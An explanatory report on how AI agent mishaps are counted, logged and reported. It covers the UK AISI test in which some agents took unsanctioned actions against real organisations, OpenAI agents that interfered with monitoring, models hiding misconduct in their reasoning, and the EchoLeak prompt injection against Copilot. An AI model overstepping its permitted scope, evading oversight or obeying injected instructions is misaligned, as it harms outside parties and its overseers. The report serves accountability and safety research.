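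Some data evidently exist but remain private. For its pilot assessment, METR received non-public information on how four developers used and monitored AI internally, and it could publish only what those developers approved.

Companies probably withhold monthly totals of tool calls for commercial reasons, since privacy explains why they withhold logs but is a weak reason to withhold a total. Rivals could use these figures to see how fast a product is growing, and a company that published its mishap rate would invite comparison with companies that publish none. Existing reporting laws don't supply the missing totals because they cover incidents rather than volumes of use.

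Collectors outside the companies can't supply the totals either. Kumar and colleagues write that their registry samples public disclosures, "not deployed systems or agent runs", and that none of its counts estimates how often incidents occur. Researchers therefore rely on proxies for how much AI is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incident counts by such proxies. It also estimates how long incidents take to reach the database, so that recent months don't look safer than they were, and uses Google search trends to separate a rise in risk from a rise in attention. Correcting for the delay matters for agents. Summer Yue's inbox case, for example, took almost four months to enter the AI Incident Database.

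### The UK institute's 122 runs

A rate does exist for one staged test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions outside the permitted scope, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. The share of runs with at least one such action was:

10 ÷ 122 = 8.2 per cent

AISI reviewed every run with both automated scans and experts, so the numerator doesn't depend on a user noticing something and posting about it. If the runs had been fully independent, the 95 per cent interval would be about 4.5 to 14 per cent. But one agent left material online that later agents found and used, so the real uncertainty is greater.

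The 8.2 per cent is also an average over very different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3 per cent |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 per cent |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run and the same share of that model's runs had been affected, about 26 runs would have been affected and the headline rate would have been 21 per cent.

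None of these figures gives the rate in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access, a combination it says is unavailable to the public. The agents had a difficult hacking task and no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. These conditions probably made unsanctioned actions more common than they would be in an office. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

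The agents in the test had no user's folders or invoices to handle, so the test could not measure how often an agent deletes the wrong folder or pays the wrong invoice. The rate of such ordinary mishaps could therefore be higher than 8.2 per cent.

### What a clean record can prove

The 44 runs without an unsanctioned action don't show that the five other models never take one. If each run has the same independent chance p of a mishap, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

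(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For the 44 runs, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 44, or about 7 per cent. The exact calculation gives 6.6 per cent, since the rule slightly overstates the bound when there are few runs. Both figures assume that all five models have the same mishap rate. A model with only 9 of the runs would have its own bound of about 28 per cent, higher than the share observed for Mythos 5.

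The rule is useful to anyone who trusts an agent because it has never gone wrong. A user who has had 100 sessions without a mishap can rule out a mishap rate above about 3 per cent. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, she would need 3,000 such sessions, and they would have to resemble her future work. As Yue discovered, having an agent sort the same small folder a thousand times reveals little about how it will handle a real inbox.

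If reviewers catch only a share s of mishaps, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (s × n). OpenAI's monitor raised no alerts of the highest severity in tens of millions of trajectories. With n assumed to be 20 million, the bound is about 1 in 7 million if the monitor catches every such event, and about 1 in 700,000 if it catches a tenth of them. OpenAI reserves that level for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, so the bound doesn't apply to ordinary accidents.

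### Crashes and miles in self-driving cars

Miles driven are a natural denominator for self-driving car mishap rates, but getting the mileage figures took both regulation and a company's own records. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares three sources of American data.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes that involve automated driving. Its data have much the same weaknesses as agent incident databases. The data don't include miles driven, so a company with a large fleet can have more crashes on file even if its cars are safer. Several reports may also describe the same crash, and companies differ in how much they can learn about a crash.

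California required companies testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to report the distance they drove and every disengagement, which is when the automated system stopped driving or a person took over. Journalists or investors could divide one by the other and rank the companies, although the state's motor vehicle department did not intend the reports for that. Companies reported differently and chose their own routes and conditions, so one that tested on difficult city streets could look worse than one that stayed on quiet roads. The reports also left out tests on private roads and in other states, and California has since changed its requirements, which makes comparisons across years harder.

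The strongest evidence came from Waymo, an operator of driverless cars, because it knew its own mileage. One study compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider this better evidence than raw crash counts, but the result still depends on whether the benchmark matches the places, road types and conditions in which the cars drove. Critics can also object that the company being judged supplied the data. Lin and colleagues accept that operators may have to be involved, since nobody else has the full records, and ask for open methods and independent replication where possible.

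Seven million miles are also too few to measure how often the worst outcomes occur. If a fleet drove that far without a death, the upper bound on its death rate under the rule of three would still be 42 per 100 million miles. Lin and colleagues note that demonstrating a difference in rare, severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

Agent developers could publish total tool calls or irreversible actions as a denominator, much as Waymo used its mileage, but they would face similar disputes over whether the work was comparable. Mishaps would also be harder to count than crashes, because a crash usually leaves a damaged car and often involves a second driver, while a wrongly edited spreadsheet may go unnoticed. To judge whether an agent is safer than a person, someone would also have to measure how often office workers delete the wrong file or email the wrong client, which employers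 have little reason to track.

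## What agent logs and incident reports should contain

A mishap rate can show that an agent deletes the wrong files in 2 of every 1,000 tasks, but to prevent more deletions, a developer also has to know why they happen. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the records an investigator would need. It draws on aviation, where investigators trace an accident to a chain of causes that may run from a company's habits through poor supervision to a pilot's mistake.

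Their framework has three kinds of cause:

- *System factors* stay the same wherever someone uses the agent. They include its training, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's input, passes its commands to tools and filters its output.
- *Contextual factors* belong to a particular use, such as an unclear request, a tool that gives the agent too much access, or a web page with hostile text.
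- *Cognitive errors* are visible faults in how the agent handled the task. It may have overlooked information, misunderstood it, chosen a bad course of action or carried out a good one badly.

A cognitive error comes last in the chain and arises from system or contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues use the term only to classify behaviour and don't assume that agents think like people.

### What each record can settle

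The framework matches these causes to three kinds of information: activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. It also separates what belongs in every incident report from what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who ask.

| Information | Causes it can reveal | In the report by default | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of user prompts and outside material | Contextual | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete text |
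| System prompt and log of the scaffolding | System | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete text |
| Log of reasoning, replies, actions and times | All three | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete record |
| System documentation | System | Exact version, link to public documents | Training details, change logs, scaffolding code |
| Settings and access to the model | All three, mainly through reruns | Non-sensitive settings | Controlled access to the same version |
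| Tool information | Contextual | Name, version, functions, access requirements | State before and after, errors, how the agent got access |

A report with only the default items would identify the system and its tools but often leave the cause unclear. The user's prompt can show whether the request was clear, and a change log can show whether the trouble began with an update. Both may contain private data or trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues would not publish them in full.

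They illustrate the gap with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails. Security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public advisories pointed to causes of all three kinds, but each left a question open:

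- Copilot's scaffolding stopped neither the malicious email nor the outgoing data. Its design isn't public, so outsiders can't tell where the filters fell short.
- An attacker could place instructions in an inbox that Copilot read. Outsiders don't know much about what such an email has to contain to work.
- Copilot either failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or told them apart and complied anyway.

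The repair depends on whether the model confused outside text with the user's requests or complied despite telling them apart. Marking outside text more clearly might help with the first problem but would do little for the second. To tell which occurred, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. Microsoft's change logs would also help them judge whether the fix removed the weakness or only blocked that one attack.

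### What security incidents add

When someone attacks an agent, investigators also need to know where the hostile instruction entered and whose authority the agent used. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists what a report on a compromised agent should contain, based on input from 23 experts.

Agent logs and incident reports should describe an incident as a trajectory because an agent works over many steps, and the harmful one may look reasonable in isolation. Suppose an agent reads a forged email in March and saves a supplier's new bank details to its memory. In May it pays an invoice to that account. The payment record shows the agent using its notes correctly, and only the March entry connects the payment to the email. Failures without an attacker can be just as hard to trace. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*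 (2026), a single early decision among dozens or hundreds of steps can cause the failure, and finding it by hand is expensive and gives inconsistent results.

Pustozerova and colleagues therefore ask for several records that Ezell and colleagues cover less fully or not at all:

- Memory reads and writes can expose tampering, as with the forged bank details.
- A delegation chain identifies who started a task, which agents passed it on and whose permissions each of them used.
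- *Effective autonomy* is how independently the agent acted during the incident, as opposed to the theoretical autonomy its design allowed. An agent that is able to publish code alone may have done so this time only after a person approved it.
- Messages among agents can explain a failure that arises from their interaction even though each one works as designed. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's transcript would probably have revealed little about how 700 of them came to take part.

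They call for the same comparison for tools, since an agent may have access to many and use only one. Their list is preliminary and leaves open which items should be mandatory and how long before and after an incident the log should run.

Existing logs often lack these records. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 published logging methods. The methods commonly recorded inputs, outputs and running times, but fewer recorded permissions or reasoning, and connections between agents were recorded inconsistently. Commercial products can have the same problem. When staff call on Claude in a shared Slack channel, it works under one identity for the whole organisation, so Anthropic advises customers not to rely on the log's user fields to identify who gave it the task.

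### A worked example: the deleted folder

Suppose a developer, Mira, keeps her final reports for 2024 in one folder and some discarded drafts in another. She asks a coding agent to delete "the old reports folder", meaning the drafts. The agent deletes the final reports, and she has no other copy. The activity log might contain these entries:

| Entry | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05 | Standing rules: "Run the tests before every commit." |
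| 2 | 14:02:11 | Request from Mira: "Delete the old reports folder." |
| 3 | 14:02:12 | Permissions: read, change and delete anything in /shop |
| 4 | 14:02:15 | Folder list: /shop/reports-2024, /shop/reports-draft, /shop/src |
| 5 | 14:02:19 | Permission decision: accepted automatically, under a setting Mira chose |
| 6 | 14:02:19 | Call to the delete tool: /shop/reports-2024 |
| 7 | 14:02:20 | Result: success, 212 files removed from /shop/reports-2024 |

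This log points to an ambiguous instruction, because Mira's words in entry 2 fit two of the folders in entry 4. No rule protected the reports, and the tool removed exactly what the agent named. The agent could still have asked which folder she meant. With different contents, the log would point to other causes:

| Cause | Deciding entry | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | 2 | A request that fits both folders |
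| Excessive permission | 3 | A right to delete anything on Mira's computer, when the lost folder lay outside the project |
| Tool fault | 7 | Removal of reports-2024, although entry 6 named only reports-draft |
| Disregarded prohibition | 1 | A rule never to delete reports-2024 |

Excessive permission may be only part of the explanation, as in the dispute over Amazon's outage, because it can occur alongside any of the other causes.

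Entry 7 shows a tool fault only if the tool reports what it actually removed. A faulty tool might return only "success", which is a good reason to record the tool's state before and after the action, as Ezell and colleagues recommend. Here, a second folder list would show which folder had disappeared.

A prohibition in entry 1 would prove that Mira set the rule, but not that the model still had it in context 14 seconds later. Summer Yue's instruction, for example, probably dropped out of her agent's context during compaction. To tell whether the model lost the rule or disregarded it, investigators need the full input it received just before entry 6.

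Ezell and colleagues would class the unclear request, the excessive access and the faulty tool all as contextual factors, so Mira couldn't tell from the category alone whether to reword her request, restrict the agent or replace the tool.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much fuller logs help. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the step at which each failure became inevitable. An AI agent that searched the full logs found that step in 30 per cent of cases. It found the step in 17 per cent when it had only the outputs, and in 19 per cent when only the inputs were missing. Most of the gain therefore came from inputs, such as entries 1, 2 and 4 in Mira's log.

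Even with full logs and the correct answer to each task, the analysing agent was wrong in about 7 of 10 cases. Without the answer, it found the step in 26 per cent of cases. The runs were failed test tasks rather than harmful incidents. The experts agreed only moderately well before they discussed the difficult cases, scoring 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Finding the decisive step also depends on a rule about responsibility. If a component had the job of catching an earlier error and missed it, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the missed check. By that rule, if Mira had approved a prompt that named reports-2024, her approval would be the decisive step, even though the agent had picked the folder. The log could show both actions, but not who was more to blame.

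### What products recorded in 2026

Some products already record much of this information. Anthropic explains that Claude Code can export counters, event records and traces that link the steps of a task. The export uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data about running software. The session counter increases each time a session starts, so it includes sessions without mishaps. A company that collects this data can calculate mishaps per session for its own staff, but the export doesn't provide the missing public totals.

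The default settings would leave Mira's case unsolved. Claude Code's traces are off by default. Even after an administrator turns them on, they omit prompt text and tool input details unless further settings include them. Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, exports events only if an administrator sets this up, and Anthropic says current versions then send only metadata by default. An investigator could see that Mira had typed something and that a tool had run successfully, but entries 2 and 6 would lack her request and the folder's name.

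Both products record permission decisions separately from tool results, which would preserve entry 5. *Claude Code*, a guide from the monitoring company Last9, lists the decision (accept or reject) and its source. Cowork's documentation doesn't describe a session counter, but administrators could count the distinct session IDs in its events, including IDs from sessions where nothing went wrong.

Gaps remain even when companies store the content. Claude Code's traces mark a failed tool call as an error but don't keep its output, and by default they cut long content at 60 KB. Cowork restarts its event numbers when a paused session resumes, so an investigator who sorted events by number alone could place a deletion before the request that led to it.

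Agent logs do not yet have a common format. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* are meant to make agent records comparable across products, but Greptime (2026) reported in May that the conventions for generative AI were still in development. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) mentions Microsoft's Purview, which logs interactions with Copilot, and a draft internet standard for agent audit logs.

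*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a format that links a coding agent's sessions to the code change they produced. Each session log must identify the session and the software running the agent, and list events with their times. The model's name is optional, although Ezell and colleagues want the exact model version in every incident report. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a software company, and report no results from using the format.

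### Private data, retention and storage

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends selective logging and controlled access because logs can contain private data, whereas Ezell and colleagues want complete records by default. Selective logging protects privacy better, but nobody knows in advance which entries an investigation will need.

Pustozerova and colleagues ease the conflict by separating the evidence a company stores from the report it publishes. They suggest that published reports use categories instead of free text, with each category broad enough to cover several incidents, so that readers can't identify a company from an unusual combination of details. They also warn that an attacker could cause an incident to force confidential information into a report. A broad category such as "file deletion by a coding agent" would protect Mira's privacy, but it would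 also hide the ambiguous request.

Companies may also delete the evidence before anyone looks for it. Ezell and colleagues found in May 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days is enough if a user notices a mishap at once, but OpenAI took up to 55 days to find its Medicare breach. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that even the EU AI Act's six-month minimum retention period may end before anyone recognises a gradual attack.

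Ezell and colleagues propose keeping logs longer for riskier work, such as purchases and financial decisions, and extending storage if an incident needs further investigation. The extension helps only if someone notices the mishap before the log is deleted.

Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider stores no data by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest strict limits on who can get such a contract. A hospital or a bank could have good reasons to want one. The customer could keep the log instead, as Claude Code's export allows, and show it to investigators when necessary.

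The storage a log needs depends partly on how much it repeats. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest storing a full copy of data the agent can change, but only a version number for outside data it can't. Logging software can also avoid most of the repetition in the model's input. Suppose a session has 100 steps and its context grows evenly to 1 MB. Saving the whole context at every step takes about 50 MB, while saving only the additions takes 1 MB and still lets investigators reconstruct each input. After a compaction, the software would have to save the new context in full.

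Mishaps are harder to document when agents run on users' own machines, because there may be no company that holds the whole log. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to share diagnostic information voluntarily, as many software makers do. A request at the right moment might reach people who would never post about a mishap, though a user whose agent has defamed a stranger has little reason to agree.

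### Protecting the log from tampering

Most agents keep their log in a simple file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. A common way to detect such changes is a *hash chain*. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. Each entry's code also covers the previous one:

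code of entry k = hash(code of entry k − 1, k, content of entry k)

If someone edits entry 3 of Mira's log to make the permissions look narrower, the entry no longer matches its code. Recalculating that code breaks the link to entry 4. But someone with full control of the log could rewrite every entry and recalculate every code, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges about its own system. Deleting the last few entries would also leave a valid chain.

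To catch either change, someone has to store the latest code where the log's operator can't alter it. If a company keeps both the log and the code, outsiders still have to trust the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) recognises the same limit for append-only logs, which accept new entries but no changes to old ones.

The system in *aiAuthZ* can also erase private content without breaking the chain, because the codes cover a digest of the content rather than the encrypted content. Investigators can still verify that the agent requested an action and whether the system allowed it. But if the company had erased the content of entry 6, investigators might be unable to tell which folder the agent had named.

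A hash chain doesn't ensure that log entries are true. It would have preserved the false entries that METR found in transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. Kainan and Hershman note that digital signatures have the same limit, since they prove who produced a record but not that it is complete or accurate.

Recording actions outside the agent's reach, for example at a gateway that all its commands pass through, is a better safeguard against false entries. Wang and colleagues found that outside records usually contain less information about what the agent was doing, and that few logging methods combine them with internal records. Companies also have to protect the settings that control logging. In Claude Code, administrators can fix where the logs go, but a project's settings file can turn a log off unless administrators lock that setting too.

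### When the recorded reasoning may be wrong

Mira's log could include an eighth entry with the agent's reasoning, such as "The 2024 reports are the oldest, so she means those." This would support the explanation that her request was ambiguous. But Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced an action. They also cite evidence that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide its misconduct.

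Some tools try to infer reasoning that is missing from the log. Wang and colleagues describe one that works from the agent's inputs and outputs. The inferred reasoning may suggest what to investigate, but it shouldn't count as a record of what happened.

Investigators can test an explanation by running the task again on copies of the folders. They could run the same model version 50 times with the recorded input and 50 times with the request changed to name reports-draft. If the agent deleted the final reports in 20 of the first 50 runs and in none of the others, the ambiguous request would be the likely cause. If it deleted them equally often in both sets, the reasoning in the log would be a poor explanation.

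Reruns have helped only modestly so far, raising the share of correctly identified steps from 30 to 33 per cent in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. They also require the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn by the time anyone notices that the reports are missing.

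## Who must report agent incidents, and to whom

The recommendations of Ezell and colleagues are voluntary, but some laws require reporting. In late 2026, the AI-specific duties that could apply to an agent mishap come mainly from the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three require AI developers to report incidents, but their thresholds exclude most of the mishaps that users describe.

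The AI Act sets two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category defined mostly by what a system is for. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. An EU code of practice sets out how companies can comply with Article 55.

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
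| AI Act, Article 73 (start date unclear) | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No duty to publish reports |
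| AI Act, Article 55, and the code (since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports |
| SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
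| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of such models | Close to California's | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office |

### Article 73 and its start date

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its maker intends it for a listed use. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, names eight areas of listed use, including employment, education, policing, migration and the courts. An agent sold to screen job applicants would qualify, but a general coding agent normally would not, although it could do far more damage.

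Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The limit on changes could be the most useful part of the article for agents, because a company's first instinct after a mishap is to change the prompt or the model.

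Sources disagree on when the reporting duty in Article 73 starts. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The signed text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the three sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set most of the duties for them. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus does not change its date, so Pustozerova and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as its start. Latvijas Banka gives the two later dates for the reporting duty.

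The disagreement probably has little practical effect. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Agents change often, so many will probably lose this exemption, but companies and regulators could easily disagree about whether a new model or tool is a significant change.

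The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that develops both a high-risk system and its underlying model now generally reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This rule would cover a hiring agent that Anthropic built on Claude, but not one built by a small firm.

Providers also lack the final guidance that Article 73 required the European Commission to issue by 2 August 2025. The Commission opened a consultation on a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*), and Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus.

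### How long companies must keep logs

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs has been postponed too, because it is in the same sections. It will apply to providers and to organisations that use high-risk systems. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't prescribe log fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents. A company could therefore keep its logs for six months and still be unable to tell which folder its agent deleted.

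The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to retain all data it considers necessary for checking compliance.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Article 55 already requires providers to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines in days. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, but Article 55 also binds companies that don't sign. The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, 2026).

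A report must cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk. Signatories must also watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and give users and third parties a way to report them. A screenshot posted on X could lead to an official report if someone at the company sees it and takes it seriously.

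The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) counts reporting deadlines from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of its resolution. It must keep the documentation it gathers about serious incidents for at least five years, but this rule doesn't require it to keep logs of mishaps that nobody has recognised.

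The AI Office could not tell from a count of these reports how many incidents occurred, because companies may combine several similar incidents in one report. Ten reports could describe ten incidents or fifty. The count could also leave out near misses, because the code defines them but sets deadlines only for serious incidents.

### California and New York

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

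- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

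A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control.

Only the fourth definition can cover an event in which nobody was hurt. The two coding jobs in which OpenAI's agents interfered with the company's monitoring come close to meeting it, but whether they do depends on whether the agents used deception and whether the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and outsiders may never learn that such an event happened.

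The Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports from the public about the same narrow class of events. California exempts the individual reports from its public records law.

New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law. The main difference for reporting is the deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The shorter deadline makes companies report sooner, but it doesn't extend the requirement to ordinary mishaps.

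### Three mishaps and the thresholds

If a coding agent at a small European software firm deleted the firm's live customer database and the backups, Article 73 would not apply even after 2027, because the agent isn't a high-risk system. Under the code, the model's developer might have to report the loss as serious harm to property, depending on whether data counts as property, how much harm is serious, and whether the developer hears about it. SB 53 would require a report only if the loss exceeded $1 billion.

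The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law, is more likely to apply. Under the GDPR, the accidental destruction of personal data is a data breach. The firm using the agent, not the agent's developer, would have 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The authority would learn about the lost customer records but would have no particular reason to count the case as an agent mishap.

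The second mishap is a wrong purchase, such as Geoffrey Fowler's $31.43 egg order. No reporting duty covers it. Fowler wouldn't count as a deployer under the AI Act, which excludes personal, non-professional use. If the same fault hit 100,000 shoppers, they would lose about $3.1 million in total, a tiny fraction of California's threshold. Someone could argue that the combined loss is serious harm to property under the code, but nothing obliges a shop or a bank to add up the cases.

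In the third case, an agent on a cybersecurity test enters another organisation's server and reads internal files. This case is the most likely of the three to require a report. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, although a brief intrusion that harmed nobody might not count as serious. SB 53's rule on unauthorised access doesn't apply, because it covers only access to the model's weights.

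| Mishap | Article 73 | Article 55 and the code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted company database | No | Perhaps, as serious harm to property | No | Yes, if it held personal data and the loss puts people at risk |
| Wrong purchase | No | No | No | No |
| Entry into another organisation's system | No | Probably, if the breach is serious | Only if the harm was catastrophic or the agent deceived its developer in a way that shows such a risk | The entered organisation reports, if personal data was exposed and people are at risk |

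Reporting duties depend on the setting. If the deleted database controlled a power grid, its loss could count as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, which must be reported within two days.

The AI Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, so OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't cover them. That argument would be hard to make for the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

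None of the AI-specific duties requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its agent entered. If the Medicare breach had happened in the EU, the code might have required OpenAI to report it to the AI Office within five days of discovering it, but the European counterpart of Services Australia would have had to wait for OpenAI or the office to inform it.

Article 73 also does not cover weaknesses that nobody has exploited. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a compromised agent does not trigger the duty to report unless harm results. EchoLeak, the flaw that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak confidential data, would have been reportable only if someone had used it to cause one of the listed harms.

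### Confidential reporting in aviation

When laws require reports only of severe harm, reporting small mishaps and near misses is voluntary. American aviation has collected voluntary reports of this kind since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early, killing 92 people. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

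The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to collect reports itself. Few people wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licence, so NASA took over collecting the reports. The FAA pays for most of the system, but NASA has no power over anyone's licence. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not reveal a lack of competence. The person must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent the report to NASA within ten days.

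NASA's analysts read each report and may phone the reporter with questions, using the name and number on the form. They then return the part of the form with those contact details, date-stamped as proof of filing, and keep no copy. Before a report enters the public database, they remove the names of people and companies and generalise or delete dates, times and other details that could identify someone. This protection does not cover reports about accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the name attached.

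NASA warns users of the database not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens, because the reports are voluntary and unverified, and some groups file more readily than others. The waiver also skews the counts, since a pilot who strays from the assigned altitude has a stronger reason to file if he suspects that a controller saw it than if he thinks nobody noticed. The counts therefore establish only a minimum, as they do for agent mishaps. Fifty years of reports haven't removed this limit, because better protection makes people more likely to disclose a mishap but doesn't show what share of mishaps they disclose.

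### What a system for agents would need

An equivalent for agents would first need a recipient that neither punishes companies nor sells agents or agent security. The channels the code requires don't qualify, because users report to the company whose model went wrong.

People who report agent incidents would be harder to protect than people who report aviation incidents. An office worker whose agent wiped a shared drive probably fears her employer more than any regulator, and a regulator's promise to waive penalties wouldn't stop her employer from firing her. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but mainly employees of AI developers who work on serious safety risks. Employers would have to promise not to punish honest reports, or a law would have to forbid such punishment.

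The staff would need permission to ask questions and request the relevant part of an activity log, and then time to remove anything that identifies the user. Names are easy to remove, but a file path or a customer's complaint can identify a company just as well.

A 2026 proposal by Pustozerova and colleagues recommends supporting Article 73 with an approach similar to the EU's aviation rules. Those rules, in Regulation 376/2014, combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. They require removing identities from reports and follow the principle of *just culture*, under which people aren't punished for honest mistakes but remain responsible for gross negligence and deliberate violations. The proposal shows that a duty to report can coexist with protection for the reporter, but it has no budget, host organisation or trial.

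Companies anonymously gave METR two of the 44 cases in its catalogue, which suggests that some companies will share an incident with an outsider if readers can't tell whose it was. Two cases are too few to show that companies would do this regularly, or that ordinary users would.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

Companies object to the burden of reporting, and the objection is fair when several laws cover the same event. A single intrusion can require reports to a data protection authority, a cybersecurity authority and the AI Office, each with its own form and deadline. The EU has proposed a single entry point, run by its cybersecurity agency, that would forward each report of a data breach or cybersecurity incident to every authority concerned. Thomson Reuters (2026) welcomes the idea but expects reporting to remain complex in practice. The AI Act already eases the burden by accepting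 an incomplete first report, which helps because engineers are busiest in the first days after an incident.

A broad reporting duty could also overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that even a small chance of error in a product with millions of users can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. They handle this by recording further cases as "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes, type of harm and system. For agents, a regulator could ask for a full report on the first unwanted purchase of a given kind and a monthly total of the rest. This would keep the workload small while still showing how often the problem occurs, though someone would have to check that companies don't report new faults as variants of old ones.

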